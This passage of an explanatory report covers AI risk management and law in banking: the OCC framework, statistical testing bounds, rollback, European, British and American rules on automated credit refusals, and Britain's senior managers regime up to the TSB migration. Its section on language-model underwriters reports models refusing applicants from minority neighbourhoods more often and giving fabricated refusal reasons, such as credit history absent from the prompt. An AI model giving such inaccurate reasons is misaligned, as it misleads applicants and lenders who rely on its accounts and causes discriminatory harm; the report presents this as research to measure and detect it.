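Resilience is the ability to contain a failure and recover from it while still serving customers. This pillar also covers outside agents that use the bank's channels. If customers send their own agents to apply for loans, the bank might receive 500 applications in a minute, and its fallback staff would have to handle them if the bank's agent failed.

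Assurance is evidence that the controls still work, drawn from testing, records, supplier checks and internal audit. For example, a bank might have a well-designed cap on an agent's lending but not have tested it since the last software update. An examiner could then accept the control but find the assurance weak. Much of the framework resembles the FSB's practices, but its distinction between having a control and being able to show that it works is especially useful.

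### Classifying three uses

The OCC says a bank may classify an AI use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system (the transfer of agency) and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. The OCC can correct a mistake by issuing a new version, so by its own criteria this was a fairly low-risk use.

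The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank might consider: the decision's consequences, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the system and its data come from), scope of permissions and dependence on other systems. The table applies the most important factors to three uses. The ratings in the last row are illustrative, not the OCC's tiers.

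| | Document summariser | Fraud block | Automatic loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarises a firm's accounts for a loan officer | Stops suspicious card payments | Refuses a small firm's loan and sends the letter |
| Typical serious error | Leaves out a large debt | Stops a genuine payment | Turns away a sound firm |
| Transfer of agency | Little; the officer decides | Full; nobody could approve each payment in time | Full |
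| Reversibility | Easy until the officer lends | Usually easy within minutes | Often hard; the firm may lose a contract or close |
| Chance that the bank notices | Good if the officer reads the accounts | Good; customers complain | Poor |
| Suggested rating | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings depend on how the bank sets up each system. If the summariser can open every customer's file and send emails, its rating should rise, even though the model and the summaries are the same.

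The fraud block needs more than one rating. Blocking payment for a £4 coffee is a nuisance, but blocking a house deposit could make the buyer lose the house. The bank could let software block small card payments without human review and send large transfers to a person within a few minutes. A faulty update might still block 100,000 small payments in a morning, so the bank should also limit how many the software can block in an hour before someone checks.

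An automatic loan refusal deserves a high rating even if the software is simple. A single rule that refuses every firm under two years old can do as much harm as a neural network that refuses the same firms. Using AI does not change a bank's legal duties, and American lenders must still tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal or how to get them.

The division between the OCC's two documents does not fit this principle well. An examiner would turn to SR 26-2 if a scoring model refused the bakery but to the November framework if an agent did, although the consequence for the bakery is the same. Fixed rules may fall outside both documents. A bank can avoid this problem by keeping one list of everything that makes decisions about customers, whatever the technology.

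A bank could also go wrong by averaging the factors. Suppose it scores all nine from 1 to 5, and the automatic refusal gets 5 for consequences and 2 for everything else. The average is 2.3, which looks harmless. It would be safer for a very high consequences score to set a minimum rating that the other factors could only raise.

Broad tiers can hide differences too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, gives the example of AAA credit ratings before 2008. Investors and regulators treated all AAA debt as low-risk, whether it came from a strong company or from securities that repackaged the riskier parts of other loan pools. A bank with three tiers and 200 uses of AI will put some very different systems in the same tier.

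Several low-risk uses can also fail at once if they run on the same supplier's model. One faulty update might introduce errors into loan summaries, complaint letters and staff training. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risks, but internal reports may cover concentrations of risk, and dependence on one model is an obvious one to include.

### How much evidence is enough

Under the framework, the range and rigour of testing may depend on how material a use is. For errors that should almost never happen, such as lending to the wrong company, the 3/*n* rule gives the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors in *n* test cases.

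Let *p* be the true rate of serious errors. If the bank tests *n* independent cases, the chance that every one is clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is therefore about one error in 1,000. If the system then makes a million decisions a year, the test result is consistent with up to about 1,000 serious errors. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To reduce the bound to 10 errors a year, the bank would need 300,000 clean trials.

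A test that finds a serious error still provides evidence, but the bank needs more cases to reach the same bound.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 1 in 630 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 1 in 480 | About 6,300 |

If staff fix the error, they should test the new version on fresh cases, because they will have designed the fix to pass the old ones. They should also count failed attempts. A system with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 cases without an error. If the bank tries up to ten such versions and launches the first that passes, it has a 40% chance of launching one of them.

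The calculation is less useful for errors that a bank expects to make every day. A fraud block will sometimes stop genuine payments, so the bank should estimate how often. If it follows up 100,000 genuine payments and finds that the system stopped 100, the rate is about one in 1,000, give or take a fifth. The bank can then decide whether the block prevents enough fraud to justify the inconvenience.

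### When a clean record stops being good evidence

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the bank lends to firms in several hundred trades, but its 3,000 test files come from only 30 of them. If the agent either understands a trade's accounts or misreads them every time, the bank has in effect tested only 30 independent cases. The upper bound on the share of trades the agent misreads is then 3/30, or about one in ten.

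The people who grade the test must also recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 3,000 trials puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Planting errors in the test would show how many the graders miss.

A third assumption, that future cases will resemble the tested ones, can fail when the market changes. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one in 10,000 ordinary applications, but in one in 50 applications from firms whose sales are falling fast. In a good year, such firms make up 1% of applicants, and the agent has about a 40% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases. In a recession, they make up 20%, and the same agent would make about 4,100 serious errors per million decisions, four times the upper bound from the test. The bank could have found the weakness by testing more of these firms than it normally sees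 and reporting their results separately.

The bound also applies only to the version the bank tested. When the supplier changes the model or the bank rewrites the agent's instructions, staff can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 cases and read only those where the decisions differ, which might be 60. Some cases should be new each time, because a bank that keeps choosing the version with the best score on one set of files will gradually pick versions that suit those files.

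For some uses, testing whether an AI agent can work unchecked takes as much staff time as having a person check its decisions. If a bank refuses 6,000 small-business loans a year, an officer who spends half an hour checking each refusal before it goes out needs 3,000 hours a year. To show that an agent makes a clearly wrong refusal less than once in 1,000, the bank needs at least 3,000 test refusals. If two people spend half an hour each on every test refusal, the test also takes 3,000 hours. The bank saves time only if it can use the agent for more than a year before it needs another full test. If the supplier makes major changes every six months, and each requires a new test, keeping the officer may well take less time.

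### Parallel running, staged limits and rollback

A bank can collect much of this evidence before an agent makes any decisions, by running it in parallel with the loan officers. Staff can start by reading the cases where the agent and the officers disagree. If the two agree on 2,850 of 3,000 cases, and staff find no serious errors in a random 300 of those, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors in the agreed cases is one in 100. Up to about 28 shared errors could remain, so a bank that wants a bound of one in 1,000 would have to read most of the agreed cases.

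Parallel running also can't test anything that depends on the agent's own actions. A loan agent can't email the bakery's owner for a tax return while an officer is asking for the same document. The bank can test those conversations with staff playing customers, but real owners will send the wrong file, reply a week late or answer a different question.

The bank must be willing to act on a bad result, as was the bank that postponed its machine-learning trading model. That model's results were inconsistent and its training data was unrepresentative. According to the Financial Stability Board's case study, it was also more complex than the old model, and so harder to assess, and other aspects of it did not fully match the conditions of the trading business. The case study gives no trading results, but the bank's reluctance to rely on a partial advantage makes sense, because even if two models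 are equally good, the new one will do better in at least seven months out of 12 about 39% of the time.

The bank could wait because its old model still worked. A lender that closes its loan department before testing is complete will find a bad result much harder to accept.

Once an agent begins to act, the bank can raise the agent's limits as its record grows. Suppose the bank will accept an expected loss of £10,000 a month from serious errors, even if the true error rate is at the upper bound. If each serious error loses the whole loan of *c* pounds, then after *n* clean decisions the agent may make up to 10,000 × *n* / (3*c*) loans a month.

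| Clean decisions so far | Loans a month at £1,000 each | Loans a month at £5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Ten times as many clean decisions can justify ten times as many loans or loans ten times as large, but not both. Larger loans may also involve errors that never arise with small ones, such as misreading a company's ownership, so the bank should test the AI on some larger loans before moving to the next column. It should also change one thing at a time, because if it doubles the loan limit and admits restaurants in the same week, it won't know which change caused any rise in errors.

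This rule covers only errors that staff can find by rereading a file, so the bank still needs its cap on loans whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. That cap will often restrict the agent more than the table does, especially in its first year.

The bank also needs to be able to roll back, which means returning to an earlier version, an older system or human decisions when something goes wrong. It should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. A partial rollback may be enough. The Financial Stability Board suggests limiting a system to lower-risk areas until concerns ease, so the bank might let the agent keep handling £1,000 loans while staff investigate its errors on £5,000 ones.

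An untested rollback can make matters worse, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. A bank should therefore practise returning to the old version, using realistic cases, and check that the supplier will keep that version available.

Restoring old software does not reverse the new version's decisions. Suppose an agent wrongly refused loans to 80 firms before the rollback. Staff would have to find those firms in the agent's records, reconsider their applications and contact the owners, some of whom may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank might restore its software in ten minutes but need a month to correct the effects on customers, and it should count both periods when it decides how reversible a use is.

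### Flexible guidance and the banks it leaves unsure

The best argument for flexible guidance is what happened under SR 11-7, which regulators wrote for statistical models. Banks that tried to apply it rigidly to language models did not know how to comply, and this slowed even careful projects. An American Banker article criticises SR 26-2 but accepts that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the room for responsible innovation.

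Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have also signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still face up to the risks. For example, a rule written for the chatbots of 2024 might have covered what they told customers but missed agents that move money. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks that examiners can use some of their existing tools to check that these systems operate safely.

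Flexibility matters most to small banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A bank with 40 staff and one document summariser would gain little from the testing programme that a national lender needs.

But flexible guidance can leave a bank unsure what will satisfy its examiner. American Banker's article argues that SR 26-2 removed a framework for generative and agentic AI without replacing it. Examiners would still ask how the bank tested its agents and who had challenged the results. The November framework partly answers this complaint by showing banks which topics examiners may raise. It sets no enforceable standard, however, so one examiner might accept 3,000 clean trials of an agent and another might ask for 30,000.

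Guidance can also have more force than the term implies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the regulators had issued it as guidance. Morrison Foerster expects the new framework to give banks some idea of what examiners may consider. A cautious bank might treat every illustrative control as compulsory, while a bolder competitor might ignore most of them.

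*The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, from the Consumer Bankers Association, another trade group, makes the complaint more strongly, saying that "ambiguity kills" innovation. It cites the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a 1978 law that set basic consumer protections and liability for electronic payments, and argues that this clarity helped them grow. The Act mostly settled who would bear a loss and still let banks choose much of their own technology, so the example is a better argument for clear rules on liability than for detailed rules on how to test an AI agent.

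Clearer liability would help banks because they may have little protection now. American Banker's article reports that contracts cap suppliers' liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank pays £300,000 a year for an agent that causes £5 million of losses, such a contract would leave at least £4.7 million that the bank couldn't recover from the supplier.

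The OCC could also clarify its testing expectations without setting one number for every bank. The Financial Stability Board already prefers banks to set performance thresholds before they see the results. An examiner could ask each bank to write down, before a trial, how many cases it will test, what counts as a serious error and which result would stop the launch. A bank that chose 300 cases for a system making a million decisions a year would then have to justify a test that could miss 10,000 serious errors each year.

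## The Schufa ruling and the law on automated credit decisions

The OCC's framework helps examiners judge a bank, but a refused applicant can't ask to see the bank's test results. European, British and American laws do give applicants some rights. Europe has special rules for automated decisions, while the United States requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a machine made the decision.

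### The dispute over OQ's score

Schufa is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay. It groups each person with others who share their characteristics and predicts that they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after Schufa sent it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

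The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order Schufa to do more, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

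In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa ruling, the judges asked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it affected OQ enough. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability such as Schufa's credit score, and nobody disputed that software produced it. The effect depended on how lenders used the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loans "in almost all cases" when the score was low. The judges therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

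The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how Schufa had calculated it. This argument is convincing and would apply equally to a bank that buys an AI agent from a supplier and cannot see how it works. But the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about low scores and set no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers can't tell from the ruling whether Article 22 applies.

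Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated credit decisions in principle, even if the applicant never objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Even then, the applicant must be able to get a person to intervene, give their view and contest the result. An online lender that promises an answer in seconds can argue that it needs automation for the contract, but a lender that takes three days would find this harder. Consent is a weak basis if applicants who refuse it cannot get a loan.

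The GDPR protects people, not companies. If the bakery from the earlier examples belongs to a sole trader, Article 22 can apply to the loan. If the bakery is a limited company, the article applies only if the bank also scores the owner, for example because it wants a personal guarantee.

### Why a signature is not enough

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal, making the system human-in-the-loop on paper. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that human involvement at the banks made no difference in the Schufa case, because staff followed the scores almost every time. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, token involvement is also not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

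Strictly, the ruling covers a score that one company produces and another uses. A bank that scores its own applicants has the information needed to explain the result, so the same gap in legal protection doesn't arise. Still, a court would probably treat a bank's own score the same way if staff accept it without real review, since the effect on the applicant is the same.

A bank that wants to show that its officers really decide should look at how often they override low scores, because their overall rate of agreement with the score can make their judgement look more independent than it is. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 score below the cut-off. Officers refuse 196 of those 200 and 160 of the 800 who passed. They agree with the score on 836 applications, or 84%, but override only 2% of the low scores. That 2% is the figure closest to the one that mattered in the Schufa case.

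Even 2% doesn't prove that the officers were rubber-stamping, because they may have read every file and agreed with the score. To check, the bank could hide the score from officers on a random sample of low-scoring files. If they still refuse 95% of them, they are reaching much the same decisions by themselves. If they refuse only 60%, the score is changing their decision in many cases. The law doesn't require this test, but it would show far better than a signature whether the officers decide for themselves.

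### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian case concerns what applicants must be told. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This did not explain the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that CK had already received enough information.

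A court-appointed expert recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the calculation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed her right to an explanation but described a simpler one. The company has to explain in plain language which of her data it used and the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard. It may be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result.

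Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. A supplier's confidentiality clause therefore doesn't determine what a bank's applicants may be told. Before signing the contract, the bank should make sure that it can get an explanation for each refusal.

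### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU AI Act also regulates the AI system itself. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance is also high-risk. The developer must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. A bank or insurer that uses the system must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that they are subject to its use. Before first using the system, the bank or insurer must also assess who might be harmed and how it would handle their complaints. A bank that builds its own scoring system has both sets of duties.

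As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. An existing scoring model is generally exempt from the new duties until someone changes its design significantly. This saves banks work but also gives them a reason to keep old models too long.

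Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for using data on ethnicity to detect bias. This change could help banks sooner. A bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a model refuses more people from one ethnic group, but the GDPR normally forbids it to process that data.

Once the credit-scoring duties apply, people significantly affected by a decision will also be able to ask what part a high-risk system played in it, even if an officer made the final decision. A bank will then gain even less from having an officer sign off in name only, because it will owe an explanation either way.

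### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A lender may now let software refuse a loan on almost any of the usual legal grounds for handling personal data, without having to show that the contract requires it or that the applicant consented. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions based on especially sensitive data, so an insurer that uses health records to price life cover has less freedom than a lender that uses payment records.

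The lender must still tell applicants about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The Act treats a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal signature doesn't make it a human decision in Britain either. But a British lender has less reason to add one, because it can automate the decision openly and have its officers review the cases that applicants contest.

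### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant, and must give specific reasons for a refusal or explain how to get them. The law also covers companies, with lighter notice rules for larger ones, so an incorporated American bakery has this right too.

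The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, the official guide to these notices, states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender has a fixed rule of refusing everyone who has been bankrupt, it must give bankruptcy as the reason for those refusals. If an applicant passes the scoring but an officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. However, the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

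The guide allows several ways of picking reasons from a credit score. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed. The table shows this comparison for an invented applicant who needs 600 points to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 160 | 200 | −40 |
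| Time at current address | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| Debt compared with income | 190 | 185 | +5 |
| Time in current job | 140 | 125 | +15 |
| Total | 570 | 600 | −30 |

An American lender would list the payment record first and the time at the address second. It would not list debt, because the applicant already scores slightly better than average on it. A European lender could tell the applicant that paying off a €2,000 card debt would have added 35 points and secured the loan. Both explanations are true, but the European one tells the applicant what they could do about the refusal rather than what counted against them. However, many changes could have secured the loan, and a lender could choose a useless one, such as ten more years in the same job.

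### What changed in American fair lending

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among them a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the guidance had made clear that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the CFPB, in its withdrawal notice, did not question the content of any of the documents. Regulation B also still requires specific reasons for a refusal, so a lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to give vague ones.

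In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) went much further by removing disparate impact from the regulation. Under this legal theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender can't justify it. The CFPB reasoned that the Act's text prohibits discrimination but does not mention effects. The older view that the Act allows disparate impact claims relied on 1970s reports from both houses of Congress, which indicated that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

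The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, the same source reports. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement.

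Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact because the Supreme Court accepted the theory in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The federal change matters more for car loans, credit cards and small-business lending.

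Whether the law tests for intent or compares outcomes matters more for AI than for loan officers. An officer who dislikes an ethnic group might say so in an email, but a model has no intentions, and its developers may not know that one of its inputs is a proxy for race. Comparing outcomes can reveal such cases, most of which an intent test will miss.

### Earnest's student loans

Massachusetts used state law in this way against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state's Attorney General accused the company of failing to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest settled in July 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations.

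Earnest's process had three stages, and "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). One rule allegedly rejected people because of their immigration status. The state also objected that a model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income and payment record could get different results because they went to different colleges, and colleges with high default rates tend to have more Black and Hispanic students.

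A college's default rate might still help predict repayment, so a lender should measure how much it helps. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black graduates apply. A model that uses the college's default rate approves 600 white and 420 Black applicants, and 4.0% of the loans default. Without that input, the model approves 590 white and 510 Black applicants, and 4.1% of the loans default. The lender would struggle to defend the input under a disparate impact test, because it leads the model to refuse 90 more Black applicants while lowering the default rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but could probably keep it under a test of intent.

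The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the investigation of Earnest also covered manual underwriting, and that the state found too little oversight of how staff overrode the models. Adding people would therefore not have solved Earnest's problem. Under the settlement, Earnest must set up a governance structure for its models and report regularly on its compliance. These duties probably matter more than the payment, which is small for a national lender.

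### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Earnest's models made predictions from fixed inputs. The best-known test of language models in lending is a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each one. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. At a low score of 640, the model approved 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black ones. Older and newer models from three companies showed similar gaps. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to be unbiased, the approval gap disappeared.

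The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old and few lenders would state an applicant's race in a prompt. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used a less direct signal, the applicant's neighbourhood. They made 8,373 pairs of applications, with the same income, loan and debts within each pair. One application gave the applicant's real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other gave a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

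Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 55% of applications, compared with 34% of their twins. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions about equally often. But when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 8% of their twins. A bank that compared only approval rates would have cleared this model, even though some applicants would not have known what to correct.

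Instructions to avoid bias were much less reliable than in the earlier study. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12 points to 5.6, but telling the same model that it was a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to obey the law increased another model's gap, and all four models became more likely to give "other" as a reason, mainly for minority neighbourhoods.

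The study is recent, but it tested four small models, three from 2024 and one adapted from a 2024 model, so the gaps may not exist in the systems a bank would buy today. The prompts included the percentage of minority residents, which a sensible lender would leave out, and omitted the credit score, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format different from the ones the models were trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective. The results are good evidence that approval rates can hide a difference in treatment, but weak evidence of how large that difference is in real lending.

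### When a fluent reason is not the cause

When Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, refused both versions of an application in Georgia, it gave credit history as a reason for 53% of the versions from Black neighbourhoods and 46% of the matching versions from white neighbourhoods. The prompt contained no credit history. A refusal letter with this reason would look normal, and an applicant with a good credit record might spend months trying to repair it.

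A scoring model's reasons come from the same points that produced its decision, so anyone with the table can check them. In this study, the language model wrote its decision first and then its reasons. It generates the reasons as text that plausibly follows a refusal, and nothing in that process ensures that they match whatever determined the decision. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the decision, but it may still leave out the fact that mattered most.

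A bank can test a reason by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose a language model gives high debt as the reason for 1,000 refusals. Staff reduce the debt in each file to a comfortable level, change nothing else and run the files again. If 900 become approvals, the reason is usually right, but if only 300 do, debt was not the cause of the other 700 refusals, or not the only cause. Staff should also change facts that the refusal letter did not mention, such as the neighbourhood, to find hidden causes. If the model's answers vary, they need to repeat each run several times.

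A safer design is to let a scoring model make the decision and a language model only write the letter. A simple program can then check that the letter gives exactly the reasons the scoring model produced. This would make it much easier for the lender to meet the American requirement to give accurate reasons and the European requirement to explain the procedure it actually applied.

People's stated reasons are not always reliable either. An analysis of confidential American mortgage data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that lenders gave "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. But a manager can question an officer about a particular file and compare the answers with the officer's notes. A language model asked to justify its decision may just produce another plausible text.

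### Protecting applicants or preserving worse decisions

Critics of Article 22 can argue that it is misdirected because it restricts decisions for being made by software, whether or not a person would do better. In the car-loan experiment, the underwriters did worse than the software. American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for a common type of mortgage in 2023, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, and gaps remain after accounting for income, debts and credit scores. Many of those lenders already used automated underwriting, so the figures don't isolate human judgement, but they give little reason to keep things as they are.

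| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software refuse a loan alone? | Only under one of three exceptions | Yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Yes |
| What can the applicant learn? | How the lender used their data in the automated decision | That the decision was automated, and information about it | The main reasons for any refusal |
| Can the applicant get a person to review an automated refusal? | Yes | Yes | No general federal right |
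| Does the law cover companies? | No | No | Yes |

The best argument for special rules for software is that many lenders may rely on the same score. Suppose officers at five banks each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent. All five banks would then refuse only one sound applicant in 100,000. If they all followed a single score with the same error rate, they would all refuse one in ten. Officers' mistakes are not really independent, since they often read the same credit file. An applicant who can't get a second opinion from another bank has a stronger need to see the reasons and challenge them. If CK had not been able to demand an explanation, she could not have known that her good score was not the one that counted.

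This supports the rights to an explanation and a review more than it supports a ban in principle. A ban encourages banks to add a person to the process even if that person doesn't improve the decision. The Schufa ruling only partly removes this incentive, because it doesn't define "strongly". The American duty to give reasons avoids the problem because it applies to every refusal. But an applicant who receives an accurate reason for an unfair refusal may have nobody to appeal to, and the CFPB no longer looks for unfair patterns that nobody intended.

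Britain's approach makes better use of staff. If a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and an officer spends one minute signing each refusal, the signing takes about 167 hours. If software refuses them instead and 3% ask for a review, officers could spend half an hour on each of those 300 files in 150 hours. But many people with a good case never ask, as insurance appeals show. The lender could use the remaining 17 hours to review 34 refusals chosen at random from the people who didn't ask, and review more if it found mistakes.

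## Britain's senior managers regime and the TSB case

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime governs who inside a lender is responsible when its software wrongly refuses applicants. These rules are separate from the applicants' own rights, which apply against the lender. The closest precedent for AI is a computer migration that went wrong in 2018 at TSB, a high-street bank. The migration involved no AI, but the regulator had to decide what an executive should do when a bank depends on technology that another company built.

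### How the regime assigns responsibility

The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers too. Each firm divides its business among senior managers, whom the regulators approve, and gives each one a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in small-business lending, the FCA and the PRA can look up who was in charge of that lending at the time.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds for action against a senior manager. One is that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The other is that the manager broke the regulators' conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control and within the regulations. The penalty can be a fine or a ban. The regulator has to prove the failure,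 and a bad result, such as losses on ordinary loans in a recession, is not enough by itself.

The FCA and the PRA say that firms don't need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operating officer, who normally runs the technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that the head of a business area could escape responsibility by blaming either of them. If an AI agent decides on the bakery's loan, the head of small-business lending is still responsible for the lending. JPMorgan names an owner for each agent, but that owner could be a middle manager with no such legal duty.

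### TSB's migration

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems belonging to Lloyds, its former parent. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run it with 85 subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain, joined TSB as chief information officer that October. The PRA's final notice on Abarca records that he was responsible for the migration programme and TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

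TSB planned to move in November 2017 but postponed because it wasn't ready. The few services it had already transferred, including the mobile app and cash machines, had problems. In October, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery from incidents had been too slow.

On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the new date, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready by 19 April, although some tests were unfinished. Three of the four subcontractors that SABIS considered critical had given assurances, which SABIS had requested only the day before. The fourth did so on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds systems.

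Abarca then told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared. His one paragraph on this ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board also had a 972-page memorandum, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

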